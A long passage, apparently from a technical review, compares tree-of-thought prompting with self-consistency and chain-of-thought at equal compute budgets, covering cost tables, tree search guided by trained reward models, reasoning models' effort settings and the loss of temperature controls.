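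Their program converts a security audit into structured data, uses the code analysis tool Slither to find the faulty lines, and then has a model explore several repairs in three steps, discarding the weak ones as it goes. The researchers compiled each patch and checked it by hand. They tested the program on 50 real vulnerabilities from Code4Rena, a site that runs public security audits, and compared the results with those of ContractTinker, an earlier tool that combines code analysis with a single chain of thought.

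| Measure | ContractTinker (chain of thought) | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one patch | 50% | 62% |
| Success with any of three patches | 78% | 84% |
| Defective patches | 38% | 22% |
| Invalid patches | 10% | 4% |

With one patch each, tree-of-thought prompting repaired 31 vulnerabilities and chain-of-thought prompting repaired 25. With three patches, the totals were 42 and 39. The smaller gap suggests that the chain could often produce a working repair, but not as its first patch, so much of the tree's advantage may come from choosing among candidates before committing to one.

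With only 50 cases, a gap of six could be chance. Zhu and colleagues also added their own module for reading audit reports, so the tree is not the only difference between the two tools, and better information about the fault would help any method of reasoning. The main comparison is with a chain of thought, so it doesn't measure how many of these faults a model could repair by answering directly.

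## Accuracy when the computing cost is equal

Most of the comparisons so far are between a tree search that calls the model dozens of times and a single reply, so the tree search had extra attempts as well as a search. A fair test gives the simple method the same amount of computing. A program can use it to ask the same question many times, then either take a vote, as in self-consistency, or run every answer through a checker, the situation pass@K describes. If a tree search beats one chain of thought but not 20 chains that together use the same amount of computing, the gain came from the extra computing and not from the branching.

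### Calls, tokens and money

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measured budgets in three ways.

| Budget | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Every reply the program samples | Length, since a one-word verdict counts as much as a full page |
| Tokens | All the tokens the model reads plus all those it writes | Price, since providers usually charge more for writing than for reading |
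| Money | Tokens read × one price, plus tokens written × another | Nothing the user pays for, but the result changes with the price list |

Which method looks better can depend on how computing cost is measured. Wang and colleagues built a method for contest mathematics that made 15 calls to the model and produced up to four answers in each. It looked better than self-consistency when they counted calls, but never when they counted tokens. They recommend tokens as the general measure.

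Reading also adds to the computation, because an evaluator has to read every candidate it judges. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested a method in which a model writes eight solutions and then picks the best. The model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain repeated sampling. Counting only the written tokens therefore understates the computation such a method uses.

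### What each solved puzzle cost in 2023

Yao and colleagues published the cost of their Game of 24 experiment in an appendix to *Tree of Thoughts*. The last column below shows the cost per puzzle divided by the success rate.

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% | $0.39 |
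| 100 chains of thought | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% | $0.96 |
| Tree, beam width 5 | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% | $1.00 |

Direct answering costs the least per solved puzzle, but it solves only a third of the puzzles. The tree costs about as much per solved puzzle as the 100 chains and solves 1.5 times as many. For every 100 puzzles, switching from the chains to the tree costs $27 more and solves 25 more puzzles.

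The budgets are not quite equal, because the tree generated fewer tokens than the 100 chains but cost more. Its $0.74 would have bought about 157 chains. The tree's published figures are also inconsistent. At the time, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. Those prices reproduce the other costs in the appendix to within a cent, but they give $0.37 for the tree, half the published amount. Either the token counts leave something out or the dollar figure is too high. At $0.37, the tree would cost $0.50 per solved puzzle.

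The 33% and 49% are best-of-100 figures, which count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 answers is right. They assume there is a way to check whether an answer is right, as there is in the Game of 24 but not for many other questions. Without one, the answer has to be chosen by a vote across the same 100 chains. That method solved 9% of the puzzles, which works out at more than $5 per solved puzzle.

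On the writing task, generating a passage cost $0.32 with a tree and $0.07 with a chain of thought. Yao and colleagues warn that a tree may require generating 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a single chain.

### Seven methods on one budget

Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency with six more elaborate methods:

- **Multi-agent debate.** Several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own.
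- **Reflexion.** The model judges its answer, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again.
- **Plan and Solve.** The model writes a plan before it solves the problem.
- **Least to Most.** The model splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in turn.
- **Progressive Hints.** Each attempt gets the earlier answers as hints.
- **Tree of Thoughts.** Wang and colleagues ran it only on the Game of 24, using the same 100 puzzles as Yao and colleagues.

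The other methods were tested on 100 random questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, the harder MATH contest problems, college mathematics from TheoremQA, commonsense questions from CSQA, and HotpotQA. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. Each question was limited to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens. That was enough for 20 independent chains, a debate of six agents over three rounds (18 calls), or ten attempts and nine reflections (19 calls).

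Self-consistency usually matched or beat the other methods. The main exception was HotpotQA, where it only tied with debate and Reflexion, and Plan and Solve did better when it also took a vote over several samples. Giving debate or Reflexion a larger computing budget sometimes lowered their scores.

These results come from 100 questions per dataset, with no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that a sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of about 3 to 8 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences. Mirzaei therefore repeated the comparison with 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The program generated 16 independent chains per question, and Mirzaei used them to calculate how accurate a vote would be with any amount of computation up to 16 chains. Each method was then compared with a vote that used exactly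 the same amount of computation.

In 36 comparisons using the same amount of computation, no method was significantly better than voting, ten results were significantly worse and 26 showed no significant difference. All ten worse results came from methods in which the model checks its own work. Plan and Solve, the method most similar to a staged prompt, differed from repeated sampling by −1.7 to +4.9 points, and none of these differences was significant. Mirzaei did not test a tree search and used a 7B model, which is weak by current standards, so the result is relevant to tree search only because tree search also relies on the model judging its own work.

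### The tree on the Game of 24

Wang and colleagues' tree experiments are the most direct evidence, and their results differ between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each method's first choice was right, how often at least one of its final answers was right, and what share of its final answers were right. For the chains, the first choice is presumably the most common answer.

| Method | First choice right | Any answer right | Share of answers right |
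|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tree, beam width 5 | 74% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4, tree, beam width 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5, tree, beam width 5 | 25% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% | 2.5% |

With GPT-4, Tree-of-Thought scores higher on every measure. The other methods stopped improving early, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap. With GPT-3.5, when a checker can pick out any right answer, the tree scores 35% and simple sampling scores 46%. Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker models do better with simple sampling, which is correct for this puzzle, where the checker exists. But if each method has to commit to one answer, the GPT-3.5 tree scores 25% and voting among chains scores 4%, because the tree's evaluator sorts the answers and the vote nearly always fails.

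The first two columns also clear up a doubt about the 2023 results. For GPT-4 at beam width 5, there were only two puzzles in 100 where the tree found a correct answer but the evaluator didn't rank it first.

### Proposing and judging

Tree-of-Thought prompting uses some computation to propose thoughts and some to judge them. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of these two steps by changing the evaluator while keeping GPT-4 as the generator.

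| Evaluator | Any answer right | Cost for 100 puzzles | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% | $159.87 | $2.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | $33.53 | $0.47 |

Using GPT-4 as the judge cost $126 more than using the cheaper judge and solved four more puzzles, which is more than $31 for each extra puzzle. GPT-4 proposed all the thoughts in both runs, so judging must account for roughly four fifths of the all-GPT-4 cost. With the cheaper judge, the search cost half as much per solved puzzle as the 100 chains in the 2023 table. The all-GPT-4 search cost more than twice as much per puzzle as Yao and colleagues reported, so the cost of a tree search depends heavily on how it is implemented.

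The evaluator still has to be better than chance. When it picked thoughts at random, the tree solved 4% of the puzzles. With one GPT-4 judgement per thought instead of the standard three, the tree solved 75%, one puzzle fewer, though the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 35%. As in the earlier tests of generators and evaluators, a weaker generator lowered the success rate far more than a weaker evaluator did. With GPT-3.5 generating thoughts and GPT-4 judging them, the tree solved only 38%.

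### Why independent samples are hard to beat

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right with probability p. A vote of five is right when at least three samples are:

P(vote right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each answer is independently correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority of five answers is correct with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, or about 68%. At p = 0.4, voting lowers accuracy to 32%, because it favors the answer the model already gives most often.

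| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

A benchmark score rises with more votes if enough of its questions have p, the chance that a single sample is correct, above one half. If seven questions in ten have p = 0.6 and the rest have p = 0.4, a single sample scores 54%, five votes score 57% and fifteen score 61%. With more than two possible answers, the threshold can fall below one half because the wrong votes may be split among several answers. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more samples on a set of questions where the right answer was not the most common one.

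Voting also doesn't require a judge. Mirzaei had a model pick its favourite of eight solutions, then took a vote among the same eight, so that only the last step differed. Voting beat the model's own choice by 5 to 17 points for the 1.5B and 3B models. For the 7B model it led by only one or two points, which could be chance. A model that judges poorly wastes some of the solutions it generated, and this loss shrinks as models improve.

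### When one stage depends on another

The calculation assumes that the samples make their mistakes separately. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give a formula for what happens when they don't. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two votes, then n votes are worth only this many independent ones:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1))

If the correlation between votes is ρ = 0.3, five votes are equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes, and adding more votes cannot raise this above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

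When the stages of a prompt depend on each other, answers that share the earlier stages are more correlated. If a prompt's notes determine the answer and are right 60% of the time, five answer calls that read the same notes will agree, so their majority vote is also right 60% of the time. A majority vote over five independent runs, each with its own thoughts and notes, is right 68% of the time. Repeating the whole sequence is therefore a better use of extra compute than repeating only the last call.

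Debate shows the same effect in practice. Wang and colleagues found that the variety of GPT-3.5's answers fell with each round of a debate as the agents read one another's answers, while independent samples kept their variety.

Agents in a debate also use up tokens reading each other's messages. Nguyen and colleagues studied agents that must read and reason within one fixed window of tokens. In a hypothetical window of 2,000 tokens, with a 100-token question and 300-token messages, each agent in a debate of five reads four messages and has 700 tokens left for reasoning, while an agent working alone has 1,900. Across five open models, four reasoning tasks and 980 matched settings, self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest in small windows and nearly vanished in large ones.

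A staged prompt pays little of this reading cost, because its notes are short.

### Problems that independent samples rarely solve

The case for a tree is strongest when any single attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a problem has three steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, a whole chain succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and 100 chains contain a right answer only 9.5% of the time.

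A tree can sample ten candidates for the first step, keep a good one and sample ten more for the next. At each step, at least one candidate is right 65% of the time, so with a perfect judge the search gets all three steps right about 28% of the time (0.65³). It writes 30 steps, as much text as ten chains. If judging took four times as much computing as proposing, the total would equal that of 50 chains, which would include a correct one 5% of the time. With a judge that finds the good candidate 80% of the time, the tree succeeds 14% of the time.

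Independent sampling could match the perfect judge, but only with more than 300 chains. This agrees with the argument in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) that tree search adds no fundamentally new ability over parallel sampling, though it may be much more efficient.

Whether searching is more efficient depends on the problem. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two puzzles. Some models learned from written-out depth-first searches, including dead ends, and searched within a single long reply. Others learned only from correct solutions and produced many short attempts in parallel. The researchers measured computing cost in arithmetic operations and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right.

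On CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies, parallel attempts were more accurate than search for the same amount of computation. Search was more accurate on hard Sudoku boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled. This is plausibly because a Sudoku attempt must get about 60 cells right in a row, which most attempts fail to do, while a CountDown attempt needs only three operations. When the parallel model solved a CountDown puzzle, it usually took fewer than ten attempts.

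The training also handicapped the CountDown search, because the model copied the inefficient order of the searches it had learned from and wrote out every step. When the researchers trained it on searches that skipped the last step, it did about as well as parallel sampling. Both experiments tested search inside one reply, without a program that scores branches, so they support the general principle more than any particular tree search method.

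### Search with a trained judge

A model that judges its own thoughts may judge them badly, so several teams have instead used a reward model trained to score reasoning steps. The most careful comparison, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), used a 7B mathematics model and a matching reward model on 23 sets of problems. In best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight complete chains. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly walks down the tree to a promising point, completes a solution from there and passes its score back to every step along the path.

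| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, chosen by the reward model | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Any of the 8 chains right | 79.8% | 82 million |

The searches generated 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8 but were no more accurate. Better judging would help more than further searching, because for 7% of the problems the eight chains already included a right answer that the reward model failed to pick (last row). The reward model's scores were also less reliable for earlier steps, and tree search depends on those scores.

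Two details weaken this result. Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7% on the science questions from MMLU, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%, and the low score looks like a fault in the run. Without that set, tree search would average about 73.0% against 72.6% for best-of-8, still a tie with 11 times the computation. On the 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the hardest in the collection, tree search solved 15 and beam search solved 14. Best-of-8 solved 9, or 12 with a different way of combining the step scores. The three-step calculation predicts this pattern, but there are too few questions to prove it.

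*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), which also used trained reward models, reports results more favourable to tree search. As the generation budget grew, Monte Carlo tree search performed best, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When time was the limit, best-of-N led at first. A program can generate independent samples in parallel, whereas a tree search has to wait for scores after each step. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) used more than 30 billion tokens to test eight open models, from 7 to 235 billion parameters, and found no strategy that was best in every case.

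### Small budgets and large ones

A tree search can also use its token budget poorly. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two tree searches with caps of 3,000 to 10,000 generated tokens per problem. With an 8B Llama model, a Monte Carlo tree search produced no complete answer on 74% of MATH-500 problems at the 3,000-token cap and on 31% at the 10,000-token cap. Mirzaei's 3B model wrote about 550 tokens per chain on the same benchmark, so 3,000 tokens would be enough for about five finished answers.

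The other search merges similar branches. It usually found an answer early but then ran out of branches, so it used only about 2,000 tokens even when allowed more. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), the accuracy of a search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero levelled off and then fell slightly on GSM8K as its budget grew. A modified version kept improving by using sequential halving, which divides the budget among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats.

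One cause of the waste is that branches from the same point are often alike. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, found that most continuations from a shared partial solution were near-duplicates, with similarity above 0.95 out of 1. Their method compares the candidates at each step and, when they are alike, keeps fewer of them and expands each one less. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, this cut a Monte Carlo tree search from about 134,000 tokens per question to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Plain beam search reached 86.7% with about 10,000 tokens, so the original search's extra tokens added only one or two points.

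## Staged prompts on models trained to reason

The 2023 prompts made models consider alternatives because ordinary generation did not require it. Reasoning models do much of this unprompted within a single reply, so staged prompts add less. The newest models also no longer offer several of the controls that staged prompts relied on, including temperature.

### Search inside one reply

OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models in 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. The key technique was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. It earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a further reward for using the required format.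 Training then makes the kind of text that earned rewards more likely.

DeepSeek did not base its rewards on the reasoning. It tried using the reasoning as a training signal and found that this did not help. The model still learned to explain its steps, notice mistakes and go back. The Game of 24 shows why this could happen. A model given 4, 9, 10 and 13 might start with 13 + 10 = 23. If it continues to a false equation, it gets no reward. If it writes that 23 cannot lead to 24 and tries 13 − 9 = 4 instead, it can finish the puzzle and earn the reward.

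The result resembles a depth-first search, but no program runs it. The table compares the two.

| Operation | Tree of Thoughts, 2023 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Separate calls produce k candidates | The model writes one approach after another, with the earlier ones in view |
| Judging | Separate calls label or vote on each candidate | The model comments on its own work as it goes |
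| Backtracking | The program returns to a saved position | The model starts again further down the page, and the failed attempt stays in the text |
| Stopping | The program enforces a limit on steps | The model decides, up to a limit on tokens |

The alternatives that a reasoning model considers in one reply are not independent, and the three-expert prompt has the same weakness. This is one reason a wrong first step can still mislead the model.

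### One setting in place of many

Someone running a tree search in 2023 had to choose the number of candidates, the beam width, the depth and the number of votes. Most developers now offer a single setting, reasoning effort, that influences how much the model writes before it answers. OpenAI names up to seven levels, though a model may support only some of them. The table omits "minimal", which is between "none" and "low" on some models.

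| Effort | Uses that OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|
| none | Voice, fast information retrieval, classification |
| low | Data analysis, drafting, customer support |
| medium | Research, coding by agents, work with spreadsheets and slides |
| high | Complex debugging, deep planning, long research |
| xhigh | Security reviews and hard coding work, if tests show a clear benefit |
| max | The most complex tasks |

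At any effort level, OpenAI's models write less for simple tasks and more for hard ones, from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The amount of reasoning in Anthropic's Claude models also depends on both the effort level and the complexity of the question, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

For many questions, raising the effort by one level is a simpler way to get more search than adding a stage, but it hides the search. OpenAI bills users for reasoning tokens but offers only a summary of them. Unlike a higher effort level, a staged prompt leaves notes that a person can read and correct between calls.

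The newest models do not allow reasoning to be switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with an effort of "none", and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 always reason. When Anthropic tested an instruction to answer directly without deliberating, Fable 5.2 still reasoned at effort settings of medium and above. This makes it hard to get direct answers, the baseline for most experiments in this field, from such models.

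### What a prompt adds to a model that already reasons

A prompt's gain is the score with the prompt minus the score without it, so the gain shrinks if the model reasons in both cases. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much it shrinks in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They tested 36 models, all but one with downloadable weights, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks.

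Each model answered in three ways. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the third, the forced baseline, the program wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, so it had no room to reason.

One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. A Qwen3 model was told to give only the final answer, but it still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. In the forced baseline, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong.

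Models often failed to follow instructions in this way. Among the 29 smaller models, 43% of the requested answers on the two mathematics sets ran past 16 tokens. On MATH-500, those long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chains of thought on the same questions. Even with a stricter instruction not to show any working under any circumstances, a third of the answers were still long.

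The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. The table shows how many points a chain-of-thought prompt added to its accuracy.

| Test | Gain over the requested answer | Gain over the forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |

Written reasoning raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 16.0 points, but prompting for it added only 2.7, because the model already reasoned without being told to on 79% of the questions. Multiplying 16.0 by the remaining 21% gives 3.4, close to the measured gain. The 2.7-point gain is the relevant figure for a user deciding whether to write a longer prompt.

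The same problem affects older comparisons. Of 20 published studies that Ariel and colleagues checked, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answers. In about a fifth of all model pairs, changing only the baseline reversed which model gained more. Solved examples in the prompt also change the baseline. When the researchers showed the models five GSM8K questions with answers but no reasoning, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The five solved puzzles in Yao and colleagues' direct-answering prompt may likewise have discouraged GPT-4 from reasoning.

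These experiments concern chain-of-thought prompts on models whose reasoning mode is off or absent. The nearest evidence on staged prompts for a true reasoning model is the PlanSearch experiment, where o1-mini, the only reasoning model tested, gained almost nothing. o1-mini had few problems left to solve, but that does not fully explain the difference. At 200 attempts per problem, PlanSearch solved between 25% and 48% of the problems that the ordinary models had failed, but only about 5% of those that o1-mini had failed.

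*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether models can propose good explanations for a set of observations. Buffer-of-thoughts prompting, which supplies a stored outline for the type of problem, generally scored higher than chain-of-thought prompting, though mostly on the more lenient of two accuracy measures. The study is weak evidence about reasoning models because it covered Llama 3 70B, an older model with more to gain from an outline, as well as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4.

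### Where long reasoning hurts

More reasoning is not always better. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that write a proof before giving a verdict with models that give the verdict immediately. They built a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each statement came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

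The researchers described each family of statements by its depth, the number of proof steps a statement needs, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. (In a tree search, depth and breadth describe the search itself.) The broad, shallow families are the boules of the title, and the narrow, deep ones are the baguettes. The deepest family builds on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), and its proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the statement.

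Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They trained one group of models to write the proof and then "true" or "false", and the other to write only the verdict. They trained both groups on statements with proofs up to the median length in each family and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad, shallow families, while the models that answered directly did better on the narrow, deep ones, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7B model on the pigeonhole statements. This held for all three model families.

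The proof-writing models' failures help explain this. The models made fewer mistakes about truth and falsity, but on deep problems they often never reached a verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 1% chance of derailing a proof. A 10-step proof then survives 90% of the time, but a 200-step proof survives only 13% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that long traces dilute the information the model needs for its answer. That explanation comes from a theory of a much simpler task, and the researchers do not present the theory as a full account of large models.

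The setting also favours direct answers in one respect, because a verdict is a single token that a model can guess from the general look of a statement. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, models making short attempts at Sudoku had no such shortcut.

Tong and colleagues caution that their models learned from ready-made proofs, while commercial reasoning models learn to write their own through reinforcement learning. The commercial models can take a shorter route or stop early, so the 50-point gap is weak evidence about their accuracy. The result is still a reason to test a lower effort level when a task consists of many similar, mechanical steps.

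### What the developers advise

Developers agree on this subject. They know their models well, but they also have an interest in making them look easy to use, and their guides usually give advice without the measurements behind it. Anthropic tells users to "Prefer general instructions over prescriptive steps", because a request to "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by a person. An earlier version of Anthropic's advice compares two prompts for a mathematics problem. The weaker one is a list of steps (identify the variables, set up the equation and solve for x), while the better one is a request to consider multiple approaches and try different methods if the first fails.

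OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its older o-series models, advises against chain-of-thought prompts and warns that "think step by step" can make results worse. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and giving step-by-step guidance only when the exact steps matter.

Some of Anthropic's advice runs against tree-of-thought prompting. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes explores too much, and for those cases Anthropic supplies a prompt that tells the model to choose an approach and commit to it. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work well, so Anthropic recommends deleting instructions to verify the answer. For most other Claude models, it recommends a final check against stated criteria. Mirzaei found that self-checking wasted computation, but only tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are probably much worse judges than Claude.

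Anthropic still considers a chain of separate calls useful for inspecting intermediate outputs and enforcing a particular sequence, such as drafting, reviewing against criteria and revising. For long research tasks, it also suggests a prompt that resembles a tree of thoughts, in which Claude develops competing hypotheses, tracks its confidence in each and updates a "hypothesis tree" in a file. New evidence from searches can change the ranking of hypotheses, whereas the evaluator in the Game of 24 relied only on the model's judgement.

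### Running the three calls on a reasoning model

The three-call template from the section on key concepts needs several changes on a reasoning model. The biggest difficulty is that the model may settle on an answer before it writes its initial thoughts. The instruction "Do not answer yet" in the thought call controls only the visible reply, so the model can solve the whole problem in its hidden reasoning and then write two sentences that fit its answer. Three thought calls would then return thoughts based on finished answers instead of possible starting points. Setting the reasoning effort to "none" or "low" for this call makes that less likely.

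Running each call in a separate conversation matters more now that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can, and by default do, use their hidden reasoning from earlier turns. If all three calls run in one conversation, the concept call may have access to a guess that the model made during the thought call but left out of its reply. Starting a new conversation for each call prevents this, as does changing the setting that controls which reasoning the model can reuse.

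Old limits on reply length can also break a staged program. A cap on output tokens includes the hidden reasoning, so a call capped at 300 tokens may end before producing any visible text, and the user still pays for it. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models.

Single prompts that act out a tree can also lead to refusals, because some Claude models may decline to write their reasoning in the reply. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list such refusals under "reasoning extraction", and the company has charged for them since September 2026. A prompt that has three experts write down every step of their thinking could plausibly trigger one. Asking for a short list of possible approaches is safer because it requests a result rather than the reasoning behind it.

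All of this adds to the token count. If the model writes 4,000 hidden tokens for each of the template's five requests, the sequence uses 20,000 before counting the replies. The fair comparison is with one request at a higher effort level, or with five independent runs of the plain question and a vote on the answer.

### Varied thoughts without a temperature setting

Temperature was the standard way to vary early thoughts, but many current models no longer offer it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from any request that uses reasoning. For Claude models, the evidence comes from Anthropic's release notes and from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models.

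| Model | What happens to a temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported, since these models always reason |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usable only with an effort of "none" |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can make the request fail with an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | No effect through OpenRouter |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Still works |

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject an effort of "none", so under the same rule they would have no usable temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes effort as the remaining control for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have probably lost the temperature setting too. People who run downloadable models on their own computers can still choose any temperature.

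A setting that has no effect is more troublesome than one that causes an error. A program written for an older model might set a higher temperature for its thought calls, run without an error, and return thoughts no more varied than before. Reading a few sets of samples is enough to notice the problem.

Losing the setting costs less than it might seem, because a higher temperature added little variety of ideas in the experiments by Bamberger, Lee and their colleagues. The alternatives often worked better:

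- **Ask for a list.** One call requests three approaches that rest on different principles.
- **Give each call its own angle.** For the ice and pebble question, one call could consider only the forces on the floating block, another only the volumes after melting, and another the pebble apart from the ice. Lee and colleagues' Mixture of Concepts worked this way.
- **Use another model for some of the thoughts.** GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off accepts a high temperature and could draft ideas for GPT-6 Astra to work from. The tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues favour adding such ideas to the answering model's own, not replacing them.

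A developer can also still repeat the same call in new conversations. The replies will differ unless the temperature is fixed at 0, though they may share one idea, as the gymnastics plans did.

### Several lines of reasoning in parallel

Some products use extra computation on a request without special prompting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a "pro" mode for difficult tasks, with the effort level set separately. OpenAI says this mode does more model work than the standard mode, takes longer and charges for all the tokens at the usual rate. Its guide does not explain what the extra work is. The billing is equally consistent with several parallel attempts followed by a selection and with one attempt revised repeatedly, so any comparison with self-consistency or a tree search is a guess.

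More is known about products that use subagents, which are copies of a model that each handle part of a task. Raschka describes an "Ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 that uses four of them. Benchmark scores for it were not available in July 2026, but Raschka expected them to be close to those of the "max" effort level, since the subagents mainly make the work faster. Agents that divide a task produce one answer between them, so they don't get the extra accuracy that comes from having several agents each attempt the whole task independently and a program vote on their answers or choose one.

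OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to hand work to parallel subagents, and notes that it may do so less often than a developer wants. Anthropic has gone furthest towards automating staged prompts. Since October 2026, a test feature has let a Claude agent write its own program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic gives the example of reviewing hundreds of documents. The model designs the stages to suit the task, which a person had to do in 2023.

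A user can measure what a parallel mode adds without knowing how it works. Suppose pro mode uses 60,000 tokens on a typical question and standard mode uses 12,000. A fair test compares one pro answer with the majority vote of five standard answers, which uses about the same number of tokens. Pro mode's hidden method is better than repeated sampling only if its answers are more accurate than the vote.
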